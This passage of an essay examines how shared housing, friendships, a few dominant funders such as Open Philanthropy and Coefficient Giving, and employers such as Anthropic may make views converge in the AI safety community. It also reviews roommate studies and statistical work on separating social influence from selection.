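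Researchers at Leverage Research, an organisation that tried to build a complete theory of psychology, lived together to save money and mostly dated and socialised with each other. Leverage provided meals and transport, handled their post and looked after them in mental health crises. Many lost touch with people outside. Teams also kept their research secret from one another, so the teams that stayed fairly normal couldn't correct the teams in which, according to Brennan, people came to believe in demons. Members who had to justify their employer whenever they went to a rationalist party began going to fewer parties, which isolated them further.

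The leader of another group, a Burning Man camp called Black Lotus, used a simpler method. If a follower objected to something he had done, he asked several other followers to talk to that person. If three told him he was in the wrong and a fourth agreed with him, he sent only the fourth, so the person who had objected heard only support for him. This worked without anyone changing their mind or lying, as long as the dissenters had no easy way to find each other.

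Most of Brennan's interviewees insisted that the beliefs themselves did the most damage and that isolation made things worse. Some people acted on extreme beliefs with little personal contact. Brennan reports that a man accused of a killing linked to a third group, the Zizians, seems to have known its leader mainly through her blog.

Shared housing and a shared mission did not always end badly. Residents of Benton House, the first rationalist group house, had both. When Mike Blume arrived there depressed, lonely and unemployed, the people around him helped him learn useful skills and recover. Brennan thinks that groups do better when they work on things that can visibly fail, such as a program or a published paper, and worse when they spend many hours discussing each other's minds. By that standard, forecasts of next year's AI progress are a fairly healthy subject for a closed circle of friends,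 because everyone can see who was wrong when the year ends. Opinions on whether alignment will fail in a system that nobody has built yet are much harder to correct.

Elizabeth Van Nostrand, who knows many members of dysfunctional groups, told Brennan that members of the same group sometimes have very different experiences of it. One major difference is whether they feel secure enough to push back or leave. In the formula for the cost of a remark, this security lowers $v_\ell$. Nora's job matters less to her decision if she could easily find another, and her room matters less if she has friends elsewhere with a spare one. By the same reasoning, Brennan advises members to keep work, housing and therapy separate, have several friends who aren't rationalists, and check a surprising belief with someone they didn't meet through the group.

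Nothing suggests that ordinary life in a Berkeley group house resembles life at Leverage, and one interviewee suspected that rationalists are no more dysfunctional than other people, only more interesting to read about. A milder version of the problem is easier to find. One member felt lazy and stupid after moving to the Bay Area, until they attended the wedding of a friend outside the community. They were plainly the most ambitious guest, and realised that they had been comparing themselves with an unusual group. If living in that group could distort someone's view of their own abilities, it could also distort their sense of which opinions are normal.

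### Can close ties make disagreement easier?

Taurus's later comment is the best evidence that friendship can make criticism easier. He still stood by his story for distant acquaintances, but less so for friends, which fits the idea that a friend is less likely to take criticism badly. Othello's experience suggests the opposite, since he grew more confident over time that he was right to stay silent towards a friend. Two people's experiences can't settle the question, and nobody seems to have recorded how often friends in the community criticise each other's work, or what happens when they do.

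The community also prizes open argument. Brennan writes that Yudkowsky surrounds himself with people who disagree with him. On LessWrong, people who know each other dispute each other's claims in detail. Habryka wrote that many alignment researchers mainly wanted to make the field look legitimate, and he put all of DeepMind's safety work in that category. A safety researcher at DeepMind called this "pretty wild" and listed projects that didn't fit. Habryka replied that he had got the idea from their conversations. The researcher accepted that some of the work had that purpose and defended it. The two had talked at length in private, but they still argued bluntly in public, and both gave reasons that others could check.

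However, norms of open argument may not help everybody. In *The Seeker's Game*, a man called Adrian says he drew odd looks at parties for bringing up consciousness and whether moral claims can be objectively true. He thought in metaphors and free association, then rewrote his essays with citations and step-by-step arguments so that rationalists wouldn't dismiss them. One reader was proud of a community that pushes people to do this. Another called the result a lie because it concealed how Adrian had reached his ideas. A third answered his question about a global consciousness with "no" and declared the discussion complete. Pressure to give reasons is different from pressure to agree, and may well improve people's opinions, but it favours those whose views already have well-known arguments behind them.

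The norm also seems to protect disagreement on some subjects better than others. People argue freely about probabilities and research, but find it harder to question someone's motives or choice of employer. Sources told Transformer in late 2025 that people generally handle the tension between AI companies and safety researchers in good faith. That is reassuring about their intentions, but it doesn't show whether people speak up, since a friend who keeps doubts about Anthropic to himself also looks like someone acting in good faith.

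In 2026 members of the community argued publicly about who was hiding their views. A MIRI staff member accused effective altruists, especially people around Open Philanthropy, of choosing their words strategically instead of reporting how they saw the danger. A well-known rationalist blogger replied that he had seen little of this, and pointed out that Karnofsky had publicly put the chance of doom at 50%. Another person, who talks regularly to the researchers in question, thought both the accuser and the blogger were confused. This person had never felt pressure from those researchers to play down concerns, and guessed that the accuser had spent less than 40 hours discussing the subject with them, possibly in total. They accepted that some effective altruists are evasive.

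The person with the closest ties knew the most about what these researchers say in private, which is a good reason to believe that person, but also had the most to lose by agreeing with the accusation. An outsider would have little at stake but also little information. Still, none of the three seems to have held back, and one wrote that another should be ashamed of himself.

Some people respond to disagreement by cutting ties. In *Influence from within on AI doesn't work so bye bye*, a farewell on the Effective Altruism Forum, an advocate for PauseAI refuses to go to parties where they would have to be nice to people who, in their view, have betrayed humanity by working with AI companies. They are willing to keep relationships "person to person", but will give no weight to anyone's position or connections in effective altruism. In effect, they offer to reduce a multiplex tie to a personal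 one. Both sides lose something, the advocate by choice. Their former friends will hear less criticism of working at AI companies, and the people still at the parties will agree with each other more than before, without any of them having changed their mind.

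## Do shared funders and employers pull views together?

Giving up a grant or a job is harder than no longer going to parties, which may end friendships but doesn't reduce income. In the Bay Area community, the people who award grants and jobs are sometimes friends, housemates or relatives of the people who receive them. The best documented case is Open Philanthropy's 2017 recommendation of a $30 million grant to OpenAI.

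### The 2017 grant to OpenAI

OpenAI was then a non-profit, founded two years earlier. In its announcement, Open Philanthropy (2017) wrote that it expected to achieve more through a partnership with OpenAI than through the money alone. Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, would join OpenAI's board, visit about once a week, and oversee safety and governance work with one other board member.

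Open Philanthropy also disclosed several personal relationships. Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky and Dario Amodei were therefore housemates and future brothers-in-law, and were also connected through Amodei's advisory role and a grant to his employer.

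OpenAI and Open Philanthropy originally disagreed about how to make AI safer. At its launch, OpenAI stressed distributing the technology widely. Open Philanthropy thought this might backfire, for example if institutions needed to keep some breakthroughs secret to prevent accidents or misuse. By 2017 OpenAI had published material closer to that view, and Open Philanthropy was "no longer aware of any clear disagreements". It said it wouldn't be surprised by new ones, because the two organisations started from different assumptions. It also expected the informal relationships between their staff to help them communicate.

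So the organisations' stated views came closer together while some of their staff shared a home. That fits social influence, but nobody has documented why OpenAI changed its position. The question was also being debated publicly, and one of the three sources Open Philanthropy listed was the blog post "Should AI Be Open?". OpenAI's staff reviewed the announcement before publication, so it was unlikely to discuss remaining differences at length.

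Open Philanthropy relied largely on its technical advisers' opinions when it judged OpenAI to be one of the two organisations most worth working with. Two of those advisers worked at OpenAI. It is unclear from the announcement whether they advised on this question, and Open Philanthropy also consulted other AI labs and safety organisations.

A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum later pointed out that nothing in the announcement suggested that Karnofsky or the two advisers had stayed out of the decision. The contributor took no position on whether the grant was unprincipled, but thought that cases like this undermine trust in the movement's institutions and make it hard to get serious concerns heard. They argued that avoiding even the appearance of impropriety would spare everyone from judging how suspicious each case is. Another reader didn't see the problem because they had assumed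 that everyone involved worked for Open Philanthropy.

The people involved in the partnership later made different career choices. According to Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity*, all seven founders of Anthropic, including Dario and Daniela Amodei, had worked at OpenAI, and they say they left to build a company that put safety first. Christiano also left OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center, and later became head of safety at a US government AI centre. Karnofsky stayed in philanthropy for several more years. Habryka later judged that effective altruists had little influence on OpenAI even while some of them sat on its board.

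Living together evidently didn't determine anyone's strategy, and Anthropic's founders broke with OpenAI even though they had worked there together. The ties may still have mattered. The Amodeis left OpenAI together, and Karnofsky now works at Anthropic, which his wife and brother-in-law run. Christiano is married to Ajeya Cotra, who worked under Karnofsky at Open Philanthropy. All three were among the people that respondents to the 2022 survey most often relied on for AI timelines.

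### How concentrated are the money and the jobs?

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*. It expected to pass $1 billion in 2026, and committed $352 million in August alone. The 2024 and 2025 commitments total $519 million, about two and a half times the $205 million that Transformer counted, perhaps because Transformer included only some of the grants.

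The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking or giving money, compares the main funders. Many of its figures are estimates, including a 2025 total for Coefficient Giving that is somewhat higher than the funder's own figure.

| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $400 million | $1 billion |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | $350 million |
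| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $30 million |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | $100 million |
| OpenAI Foundation | None | $250 million |
| Smaller funders together | About $30 million | About $50 million |

On these figures, Coefficient Giving provided about 70% of the money in 2025 and will provide about 56% in 2026. Economists often summarise concentration with a single number,

$$N = \frac{1}{\sum_f s_f^2},$$

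where $s_f$ is funder $f$'s share of the total. $N$ is 1 if one funder gives everything and 5 if five funders give equal amounts. For AI safety it comes to a little under 2 in 2025 and about 2.6 in 2026. The field has therefore become somewhat less dependent on one funder, even though that funder is spending far more than before.

The calculation treats the funders as separate, although they aren't entirely. It counts some money twice because funders give to each other. The OpenAI Foundation, the largest newcomer, is a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI. The figures also leave out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams.

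Jobs may be more concentrated than grants. In early 2026, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal for responsible scaling policies, in which companies set conditions for halting development, wrote on LessWrong that Anthropic clearly employed more than half of the field's talent, weighted by skill. In 2024, by the researcher's account, it had employed less than half, though still more than any other organisation. The researcher thought this concentration would be bad if Anthropic was wrong about key questions, or if profit and status distorted its thinking, and concluded that the AI safety community "does not really have an independent existence outside of Anthropic".

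One reader called this an exaggeration, since many AI safety organisations have nothing to do with Anthropic, and said that if the researcher meant too much of the field was too friendly to the company, they should say so. Another wondered whether the point was that organisations without close links to Anthropic have little influence. They found that plausible for technical research, much of which needs access to the largest models because many of the worrying behaviours don't appear in small ones. They didn't find it plausible for policy, governance or forecasting.

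The researcher gave no headcount, and "skill-weighted" talent depends on who judges the skill. Data on engineers in general show a similar pattern. TechRepublic's *Highest Staff Retention Rate of AI Giants is This Startup* reports that the investment firm SignalFire found in 2025 that engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as the reverse, and nearly 11 times as likely to leave Google DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse. SignalFire partly attributed this to Anthropic being the fashionable new company, and few of these engineers work on safety.

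A few dominant funders and employers could bring opinions together by picking people who already agree with them, deciding which subjects people work on, or giving people a financial interest in a particular conclusion.

### Picking people who already agree

Suppose 100 people apply for grants, and half of them expect AI to transform the world within ten years. A funder who shares that view finds their proposals more urgent, and supports 40% of them but only 10% of the others. The funder then has 20 grantees who expect a rapid transformation and five who don't, so 80% of grantees share the funder's view, compared with 50% of applicants, although nobody has changed their mind. If the rejected applicants leave for other work, the whole field will appear to have become more confident that a rapid transformation is coming.

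Funders consider agreement, at least on values. Open Philanthropy described OpenAI's leaders as "highly value-aligned with us". According to the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, Open Philanthropy now usually finds projects through its own research rather than from applications, so whether someone gets a grant may depend partly on whether its staff have heard of them.

Small employers do something similar for practical reasons. Alex Altair, who recruited researchers for a new team called Dovetail, told Transformer that it was "just so much easier" to take on someone he already knew than to vet a stranger. METR has hired people from Coefficient Giving, Longview Philanthropy and 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation linked to effective altruism. These people presumably understood the work already, but they also brought the funders' and careers advisers' ways of thinking with them.

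Critics think selection by Open Philanthropy went further. Habryka wrote that its grantees had to be people unlikely to say anything controversial, and that it never stated this rule but gave less money to anyone who didn't take the hint. One commenter, though more tolerant of political caution than Habryka, agreed and described an "intellectual monoculture" in which people checked with each other before speaking or acting. The commenter also credited Open Philanthropy with building the field and starting several important careers. Another reader gave a more mundane explanation, that Open Philanthropy had only two staff making technical safety grants and there were few good projects to support.

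These are impressions from people who had lost funding or disliked the funder's strategy. Habryka also thought, with considerable uncertainty, that Redwood Research probably couldn't get money from Open Philanthropy if it applied, but Coefficient Giving's staff have since recommended more than $70 million for Redwood over two years.

### Deciding what people work on

A funder or employer can change the subject of someone's research without changing their opinions. The clearest example is the dispute over mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out how a neural network's internal parts compute its answers. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, called the surge of interest in the field "misguided". He attributed the surge to the sentiments of Anthropic's leaders and the grantmakers associated with them.

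Academics who study language models made a related complaint, telling Transformer that many newcomers to interpretability ignored university research and so rediscovered existing methods. In a 2024 paper, Naomi Saphra and Sarah Wiegreffe explained why some academics took up the subject anyway: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza."

If Saphra and Wiegreffe are right, some researchers chose interpretability for its grants and students, whatever they thought of its prospects. This is better evidence that such incentives affect what people work on than that they affect what people believe. But a newcomer who sees a hundred interpretability projects may reasonably take each one as a separate judgment that the field is promising. If one funder's enthusiasm lies behind many of them, the newcomer is counting one opinion many times, as Nora did with the three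 people who had all read one essay.

Outside results could weaken the enthusiasm for interpretability. Google DeepMind announced in late 2025 that it was pulling back from some of its interpretability work. The researcher who worried about Anthropic's share of talent also listed ambitious interpretability among the projects that hadn't produced major results by 2026.

Employers influence research topics more directly. A former OpenAI employee told Transformer that policy, communications and legal staff searched papers for unflattering implications before publication. Researchers who expected a project to fail that review had little reason to start it. Another former researcher there thought that claims about AI's benefits faced a much lower bar than claims about its dangers. If so, OpenAI's papers would make its researchers seem more optimistic about AI than they privately are.

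Funders can steer strategy too. A LessWrong commenter thought Open Philanthropy's leaders had directed a lot of talent towards testing AI models for dangerous abilities and persuading companies to adopt voluntary safety policies, partly because they trusted the companies too much. Karnofsky did advocate such policies. But although the field's largest funder and largest employer supported the idea, a researcher who had helped write the original proposal publicly concluded in 2026 that it seemed unlikely to work, because most companies had adopted weaker versions and Anthropic had loosened its own.

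Coefficient Giving's views on AI timelines now affect what it funds. Its head of AI safety and biosecurity grants writes that their own timelines have shortened, which is one reason for spending faster. One team plans specifically for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years. When staff think an organisation should exist, they try to help create it. One result is Coefficient Giving's largest AI safety grant so far, $160 million to Resolution, a new alignment research organisation. However, most teams work by subject and plan for a range of dates, and the head thinks most of the work would be worth doing even if transformative AI took much longer.

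Advisers can also influence donors. *Joining the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* explains why Karnofsky left Open Philanthropy. A reply, evidently from Open Philanthropy's main donor, Dustin Moskovitz, thanked Daniela Amodei for luring Karnofsky to San Francisco for his first meeting with Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna. Moskovitz thought other advisers probably wouldn't have mentioned AI. One personal introduction seems to have helped direct a fortune towards a subject few other philanthropists were considering.

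### A financial interest in the conclusion

At the end of October 2025, Joe Carlsmith left Open Philanthropy after nearly seven years to help write Anthropic's document on how its AI, Claude, should behave. His *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) is an unusually detailed account of such a move. He thought Anthropic did more good than harm, but was less sure of this than he would have liked. He also accepted that Anthropic already employed a worrying share of the field's talent and that he would add to it by joining.

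Two of his concerns were about his own judgement. The first was that an AI company might be an echo chamber, since people absorb the opinions around them. He planned to keep talking to people with varied views, but he would not rule out learning things that brought him closer to his colleagues' opinions. The second was that he would own shares, so a decision that favoured safety over sales could cost him money. He accepted the shares for the time being but intended to reconsider. He wanted the money partly for donations, and partly for his family and his own freedom.

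Readers disagreed about how much the shares mattered. One thought that anyone who evaluates an AI company's safety should have nothing to lose from a bad verdict. An Anthropic employee replied that the value of their own shares affected their thinking far less than their friends, their secure, high-status job and their reluctance to hurt people's feelings. Someone else answered that people don't notice everything that influences them. Another reader recalled the argument that having all one's friends and colleagues believe something is more compromising than owning shares, and concluded that safety staff should refuse the shares and also plan for their friends' influence.

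Nobody in this exchange could measure either effect. Carlsmith did write down his views before he joined Anthropic, which might help. He put the chance that AI destroys humanity's future at 10% or more, thought that no company had an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and believed he was substantially more worried about misaligned AI than the typical Anthropic employee. If he writes something milder in a few years, readers will know that he changed his mind, but not whether the evidence, the company or the money changed it. If more people published such a record before taking a job, researchers could compare those who moved to AI companies with those who stayed outside.

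Anthropic went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. According to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, the company's seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their shares, worth $112 billion at the opening price. Coefficient Giving has directed about $8 billion since 2014. Anthropic also matches employees' donations of shares. In the discussion of Carlsmith's move, one employee wrote that relatively early staff can donate up to half their shares and have the company match them three to one.

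Little of this money has reached charities yet, and many employees can't sell or donate most of their shares until spring 2027. Dagens PS's *Därför leder Anthropics IPO till en boom för välgörenhet*, a Swedish news report, notes that the founders can withdraw their pledges and that the share price fell below the offer price within days of the IPO. It also cites a count of just over 60 current and former employees who have pledged at least a tenth of their income to charity through an effective altruist organisation. Anthropic has 5,300 employees, so committed effective altruists may be a small minority of its new donors.

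Some of these donors could fund checks on their own employer. Anthropic's safety policy calls for independent bodies to review its claims and requires that they have no financial interest in the company. Karnofsky, who led the policy's latest revision, has noted that many employees are socially part of the AI safety community and could become a major source of donations to the non-profits best placed to do these reviews. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they’ll give away billions. Where will it go?* quotes a forum user who expected such donors to be "hesitant to bite the hand that feeds them".

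Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, accuses Coefficient Giving of denying her organisation money because the funder serves Anthropic's interests. A funder could also reject a campaign to stop AI development because it expects the campaign to fail, and outsiders couldn't tell which reason was behind the refusal. Moskovitz's early investment in Anthropic makes the suspicion easier to understand. A spokesperson says that he and Tuna moved their stake into a non-profit in 2025 to avoid profiting personally. The non-profit will still have more to give away if Anthropic prospers.

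### Disagreements that survived the money

MIRI took Open Philanthropy's money for years without adopting its outlook. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $500,000 despite strong reservations about its research. A year later, Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)* (2017) announced $3.75 million over three years, intended to cover about half of MIRI's budget. An outstanding machine learning researcher had praised one of MIRI's results, but most of Open Philanthropy's advisers remained sceptical. Open Philanthropy thought MIRI's work differed enough from other safety research to have some chance of proving extremely valuable. It made further grants in 2019 and 2020, the latter for $7.7 million.

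In the 2021 survey, MIRI's staff were still far more pessimistic than people at other organisations. If heavy dependence on a funder reliably brought opinions into line, MIRI's should have moved closer to the funder's. The same announcement listed "value alignment with us" among the original reasons for the grant, so Open Philanthropy tolerated disagreement about research methods within a group that shared its basic concerns. It might not have been as patient with an organisation that considered AI risk a distraction.

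Lightcone lost Good Ventures as a funder when the foundation, through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, stopped Open Philanthropy from recommending grants to organisations that build the rationalist community. One commenter understood that Moskovitz didn't believe in the work and felt that it damaged his reputation. Habryka kept criticising effective altruism after losing the money. He wrote that most of what effective altruists were doing about alignment was harmful, and that he had urged several people to reconsider their relationship with the movement. In 2026 he announced a new grant programme, Lightcone Commons, and Moskovitz is among its initial donors.

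Habryka had alternatives, however. Lightcone earns money by renting out Lighthaven, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund's backer, Jaan Tallinn, also supports Lightcone Commons. Groups that changed their message to keep a grant, or closed when they lost one, would be much harder to find. Coefficient Giving's recent grants include $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, whose researchers have a reputation for expecting slower AI progress than others in the field. That is modest evidence that Coefficient Giving doesn't just fund people who share its views on AI timelines.

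### Conflict-of-interest rules

Coefficient Giving now has formal rules for cases like the one in 2017. Its *Conflict of Interest Policy* requires staff who investigate grants to keep a list of relatives, romantic partners, close friends, former employers, mentors and sources of financial support that might overlap with their work, and to update it at least once a year. The organization's lawyers then recommend a remedy. They may ask the investigator to tell the other people approving the grant about the tie, bring in an independent reviewer, or have the investigator step aside.

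The policy doesn't mention housemates, but it covers "any other interests" that could cause a conflict. It discourages staff from joining grantees' boards and suggests that they attend as observers instead. In 2017, by contrast, a board seat was central to the plan. Staff also may not trade shares in companies on a restricted list.

Outsiders can't see the lists or learn how often anyone steps aside. GiveWell, the charity evaluator that Karnofsky co-founded, is more open. Its *Relationship Disclosures* (2013, last updated in May 2025) names the people involved. Daniela Amodei sits on GiveWell's board, and the heads of two charities that GiveWell funds are trustees who help choose some of Anthropic's directors. Amodei takes no part in the board's decisions about either trustee or their charities.

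Karnofsky resolved his conflict of interest by leaving his role at Open Philanthropy. He explained that he no longer had much to do with grants, that he wanted to get away from the power dynamics that philanthropy creates, and that being married to the president of a major AI company made his role confusing. He also wanted to work with people outside his usual circles. He stayed on the board, at least for a time.

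Some grant recipients also have rules about whose money they accept. METR refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk, and told Transformer that it is usually stricter than that in practice. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies. As of March 2026, FAR.AI, MIRI and the Center for AI Safety had published no policy on donations from AI companies' employees.

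Conflict-of-interest rules like these apply to one decision at a time. If an investigator steps aside because the applicant is a friend, the colleague who takes over may have read the same essays and reached the same view of which projects matter. Fewer people also review each grant now because Coefficient Giving, to move faster, requires active approval from only one person besides the lead investigator for a typical grant.

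Avoiding a conflict of interest can also increase a funder's influence. Christiano's Alignment Research Center avoided Open Philanthropy's funding because of his relationship with Cotra, and METR did so for similar reasons. According to Habryka, the two then absorbed a very large share of the money available from other donors, which left less for groups that Open Philanthropy had turned down and made its decisions matter even more.

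## Could selection or shared evidence explain the agreement instead?

Housemates and grant investigators can agree without having persuaded each other. Suppose two housemates, Nora and Felix, both now expect AGI by 2030. Selection, shared evidence and social influence could each explain this, but the gap between their forecasts would have a different history in each case.

| Explanation | Before they live together | While they live together | Similar people who live elsewhere |
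|---|---|---|---|
| Selection | The gap is already small | The gap stays about the same | Agree less with Nora and Felix from the start |
| Shared evidence | The gap may be large | Both forecasts move when new evidence appears | Move just as much if they see the same evidence |
| Influence | The gap may be large | The gap narrows, and faster if they are also colleagues | See the same evidence but don't move towards Felix |

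Housemates who also work together see more of the same evidence and were probably more alike to begin with, so selection, shared evidence and influence all predict that they will agree more than other housemates. Only influence predicts that two people will agree more after they form a second tie if their surroundings stay the same.

Berkeley shows clear signs of selection. In their 2022 guide, ES and Vaidehi wrote that most members took threats to humanity's survival very seriously, had short timelines, or both. They warned that newcomers who didn't share the community's concern for the very long-term future might feel alienated. People who feel alienated are more likely to leave, so a survey of current residents would miss some of those who disagreed. Organisations also chose the area, and one reader of the guide pointed out that MIRI and GiveWell started elsewhere and moved to be closer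 to their funders.

### Why observation rarely separates the explanations

*Homophily and Contagion Are Generically Confounded in Observational Social Network Studies* (Shalizi and Thomas, 2010) lists six reasons why a boy called Ian might jump off a bridge after his friend Joey does. Joey's example may inspire him, or Joey may have infected him with a parasite that suppresses the fear of falling. The boys may be friends because they both like jumping off bridges, because they met in a club for thrill-seekers, or because an unrecorded taste for thrills drew them both to roller coasters. Or they may both be on the Tacoma Narrows Bridge as it collapses in November 1940, when jumping is safer than staying.

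The collapsing bridge corresponds to shared evidence. An unrecorded shared trait, like the taste for thrills, is the biggest problem because it can look exactly like influence. Suppose that half the people in Berkeley readily extrapolate trends and half don't, and that no survey asks about this. Everyone starts with long timelines. Each year, anyone who still has long timelines may switch to short ones, with probability 0.6 for extrapolators and 0.1 for everyone else. People live only with their own type, and nobody influences anyone else.

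After a year Nora still has long timelines, but Felix has switched. His switch suggests that he is an extrapolator, and therefore that Nora is one too. The probability that she is comes to

$$\frac{0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6}{0.5 \times 0.4 \times 0.6 + 0.5 \times 0.9 \times 0.1} \approx 0.73,$$

so her chance of switching in the second year is $0.73 \times 0.6 + 0.27 \times 0.1$, or about 46%. If Felix had not switched, it would be about 18%. A researcher who surveyed them every year would find that people were two and a half times as likely to shorten their timelines if their housemate had already done so, although the housemates had no effect on each other.

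Asking about people's earlier views doesn't solve the problem, since the example already compares people who all had long timelines a year ago. Shalizi and Thomas proved in general that if an unrecorded trait affects both who becomes friends and what they later think, observation alone can't show how much friends influenced each other unless researchers make strong assumptions about how the process works.

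Researchers can avoid this problem by recording the trait, or at least whatever part of it affects friendship or opinion, but that is difficult. One team that studied how an online service spread among users of an instant messenger matched people on 46 characteristics, and Shalizi and Thomas pointed out that a 47th could still have mattered. According to *Challenges to estimating contagion effects from observational data* (2017), available data on social networks are highly unlikely to include enough such characteristics. Another source of error is that friends tend to share surroundings that affect them both. For example, housemates in Berkeley are likely to try the same new AI model in the same week.

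One-way ties alone can't prove influence either. If Nora relies on Felix's judgement but he doesn't rely on hers, influence should make his past views predict hers better than hers predict his. But Shalizi and Thomas built a model with no influence that still produced this asymmetry, because the people whom others named differed systematically from the people who named them. The same problem would apply to any follow-up of the 2022 survey on deference. Respondents who named Cotra or Kokotajlo surely differed from them in many ways, so if the respondents' forecasts later followed Cotra's or Kokotajlo's, that alone would not prove deference.

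Researchers can also make the opposite error and mistake imitation for the effect of a shared trait. Shalizi and Thomas simulated people who only imitated their neighbours, and found that a lasting trait could predict people's choices even though it had no effect on those choices. If short timelines spread by imitation among people who happened to like rationalist essays, a survey might suggest that rationalist methods of reasoning lead to short timelines.

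A related difficulty arises when researchers compare whole groups. Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, called it the reflection problem. In a simple version, person $i$ has seen $z_i$ impressive new AI systems, and each shortens their timelines by $\gamma$ years. They also shorten their timelines by $\beta$ years for every year by which their household shortens its timelines on average. If $y_i$ is the total change and $\bar{y}$ the household's average change, then

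$$y_i = \beta \bar{y} + \gamma z_i.$$

If everyone in the house has seen the same number of systems, $z$, the average change is

$$\bar{y} = \frac{\gamma z}{1-\beta}.$$

Suppose that each system shortens timelines by two years and housemates don't influence each other ($\gamma = 2$, $\beta = 0$). Timelines in a house that has seen one system then shorten by two years. They also shorten by two years if each system directly shortens timelines by only one year, but people move half a year for every year their house's average moves ($\gamma = 1$, $\beta = 0.5$). Surveying more houses wouldn't distinguish the two cases, because both produce the same answers in every house.

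Manski showed that researchers can make progress if exposure to evidence differs both between houses and among the members of each house, and if they know beforehand which group influences people's beliefs. Nora might be influenced by her house, her employer or other readers of LessWrong, and researchers can't tell which from data on what everybody believes. Living in the same city doesn't reliably show who talks to whom. Manski thought this problem was why many economists could go on dismissing social effects while sociologists treated them as fundamental.

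### Roommates who did not choose each other

Manski distinguished three sources of evidence about social influence: records of behaviour, people's own accounts, and experiments that place people in groups at random. Colleges come close to running such experiments when they assign rooms.

Dartmouth College assigned first-year roommates by shuffling housing forms by hand, after sorting the forms by sex and by answers to four questions about smoking, music, late hours and tidiness. In *Peer Effects with Random Assignment*, Sacerdote (2001) followed 1,589 students from two year groups and found that roommates affected each other's grades and decisions to join fraternities and sororities, but not their choice of major. In earlier years, when Dartmouth had not assigned rooms at random, roommates already had similar test scores on arrival, so a study of only those years could have mistaken selection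 for influence.

Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *Smarter Living* (2002) reports that students were 8% more likely to join a fraternity or sorority if their roommates did, and up to 32% more likely if most people on their hall did. It also reports that sharing a room with a top student raised grades by about a third of a grade. That seems too high, since it would be about three-quarters of the standard deviation in first-year grades, and Sacerdote found no strong evidence that unusually able roommates had a disproportionate effect.

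Political opinions are closer to beliefs about AI. In *College roommates have a modest but significant influence on each other's political ideology*, Strother, Piston and colleagues (2020) surveyed students at two American universities before their first year and again near its end. The sample included 1,641 students, and the universities considered some preferences when assigning rooms (Ellwood 2021, *College students' political views shift closer to their roommates' views over time*). Students tended to move towards their roommate's position, but 76% chose the same one of five labels, from far left to far right, in both surveys.

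Even among students whose roommate had different politics, more than three-quarters didn't change their answer, according to Times Higher Education's *US students come round to room-mates' political views*. So roommates seem to have affected which way students moved more than how many moved. But five labels are a coarse measure and would miss someone who became slightly less conservative.

Influence can last after people stop living together, at least on simple choices. *College Roommates Shape Voting as Much as Parents* describes how Matthew Pietryka and Brad Gomez matched first-year students at Florida State University with public voting records, which let them compare 225 pairs of randomly assigned roommates. In the 2016 election, 63% of pairs either both voted or both stayed at home. About 60% would be expected to match by chance, so the difference could easily be luck. In 2018 the figures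 were 60% and 54%, a difference less likely to be luck. By 2020 there was no clear difference. Among students who chose their own roommates, 32% of pairs had attended the same high school, compared with 2% of the random pairs.

The most informative study for Berkeley took place at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Before classes began in 2013, staff divided new students alphabetically into groups of about 16 for a week of games and tours. The following March, Algan, Dalvit and colleagues (*Friendship Networks and Political Opinions*, 2023) asked students to name their friends and rate their own politics from 1 (extreme left) to 10 (extreme right).

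Two students from the same group were 17 percentage points more likely to be friends than two students from different groups, and their positions were 0.09 points closer. If the groups affected opinions only by creating friendships, those extra friendships must account for the whole difference, so each one narrowed the gap by about

$$\frac{0.09}{0.17} \approx 0.53 \text{ points.}$$

The average gap between two students was 1.93 points, so friendship reduced it by more than a quarter, a large effect after six months. But the effect would be smaller if the week also shaped opinions in other ways, for example through acquaintances who never became friends.

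Friendship mostly kept people from drifting apart. Its effect was strongest on pairs who already had similar politics, and these pairs often went on to join the same political associations. It had no significant effect on pairs who had started far apart. Selection and influence therefore reinforced each other. Like-minded students became friends, their friendship led them into a shared association, and the resulting multiplex tie may have kept them alike. If this happens in Berkeley, Nora's and Felix's forecasts might not get any closer, even though they are influencing each other. To detect that influence, a researcher would have to know how far apart they would have drifted had they never met.

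A little more evidence suggests that closer ties have stronger effects. *Understanding the role of depressive symptoms in academic outcomes* cites research on previously unacquainted roommates in which binge drinking spread more between those who became best friends. *Heterogeneous peer effects of college roommates on academic performance* reports that, among 5,272 undergraduates whose room assignments were plausibly random, roommates' grades became more alike the longer they lived together. These studies measured drinking and grades rather than beliefs, and close friends may differ from other roommates in ways that also affect their drinking.

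In a classic 1950 study of housing, Leon Festinger, Stanley Schachter and Kurt Back looked at married students at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, who had little choice about which home they got. Friendships formed mainly between near neighbours, and in the older part of the estate people who lived around the same courtyard tended to share an opinion of the tenants' organisation. The researchers found no such pattern in the newer part, where residents had had less time to get to know each other. This is good evidence that neighbours can develop common opinions, but few residents can have arrived with firm views on such a local subject.

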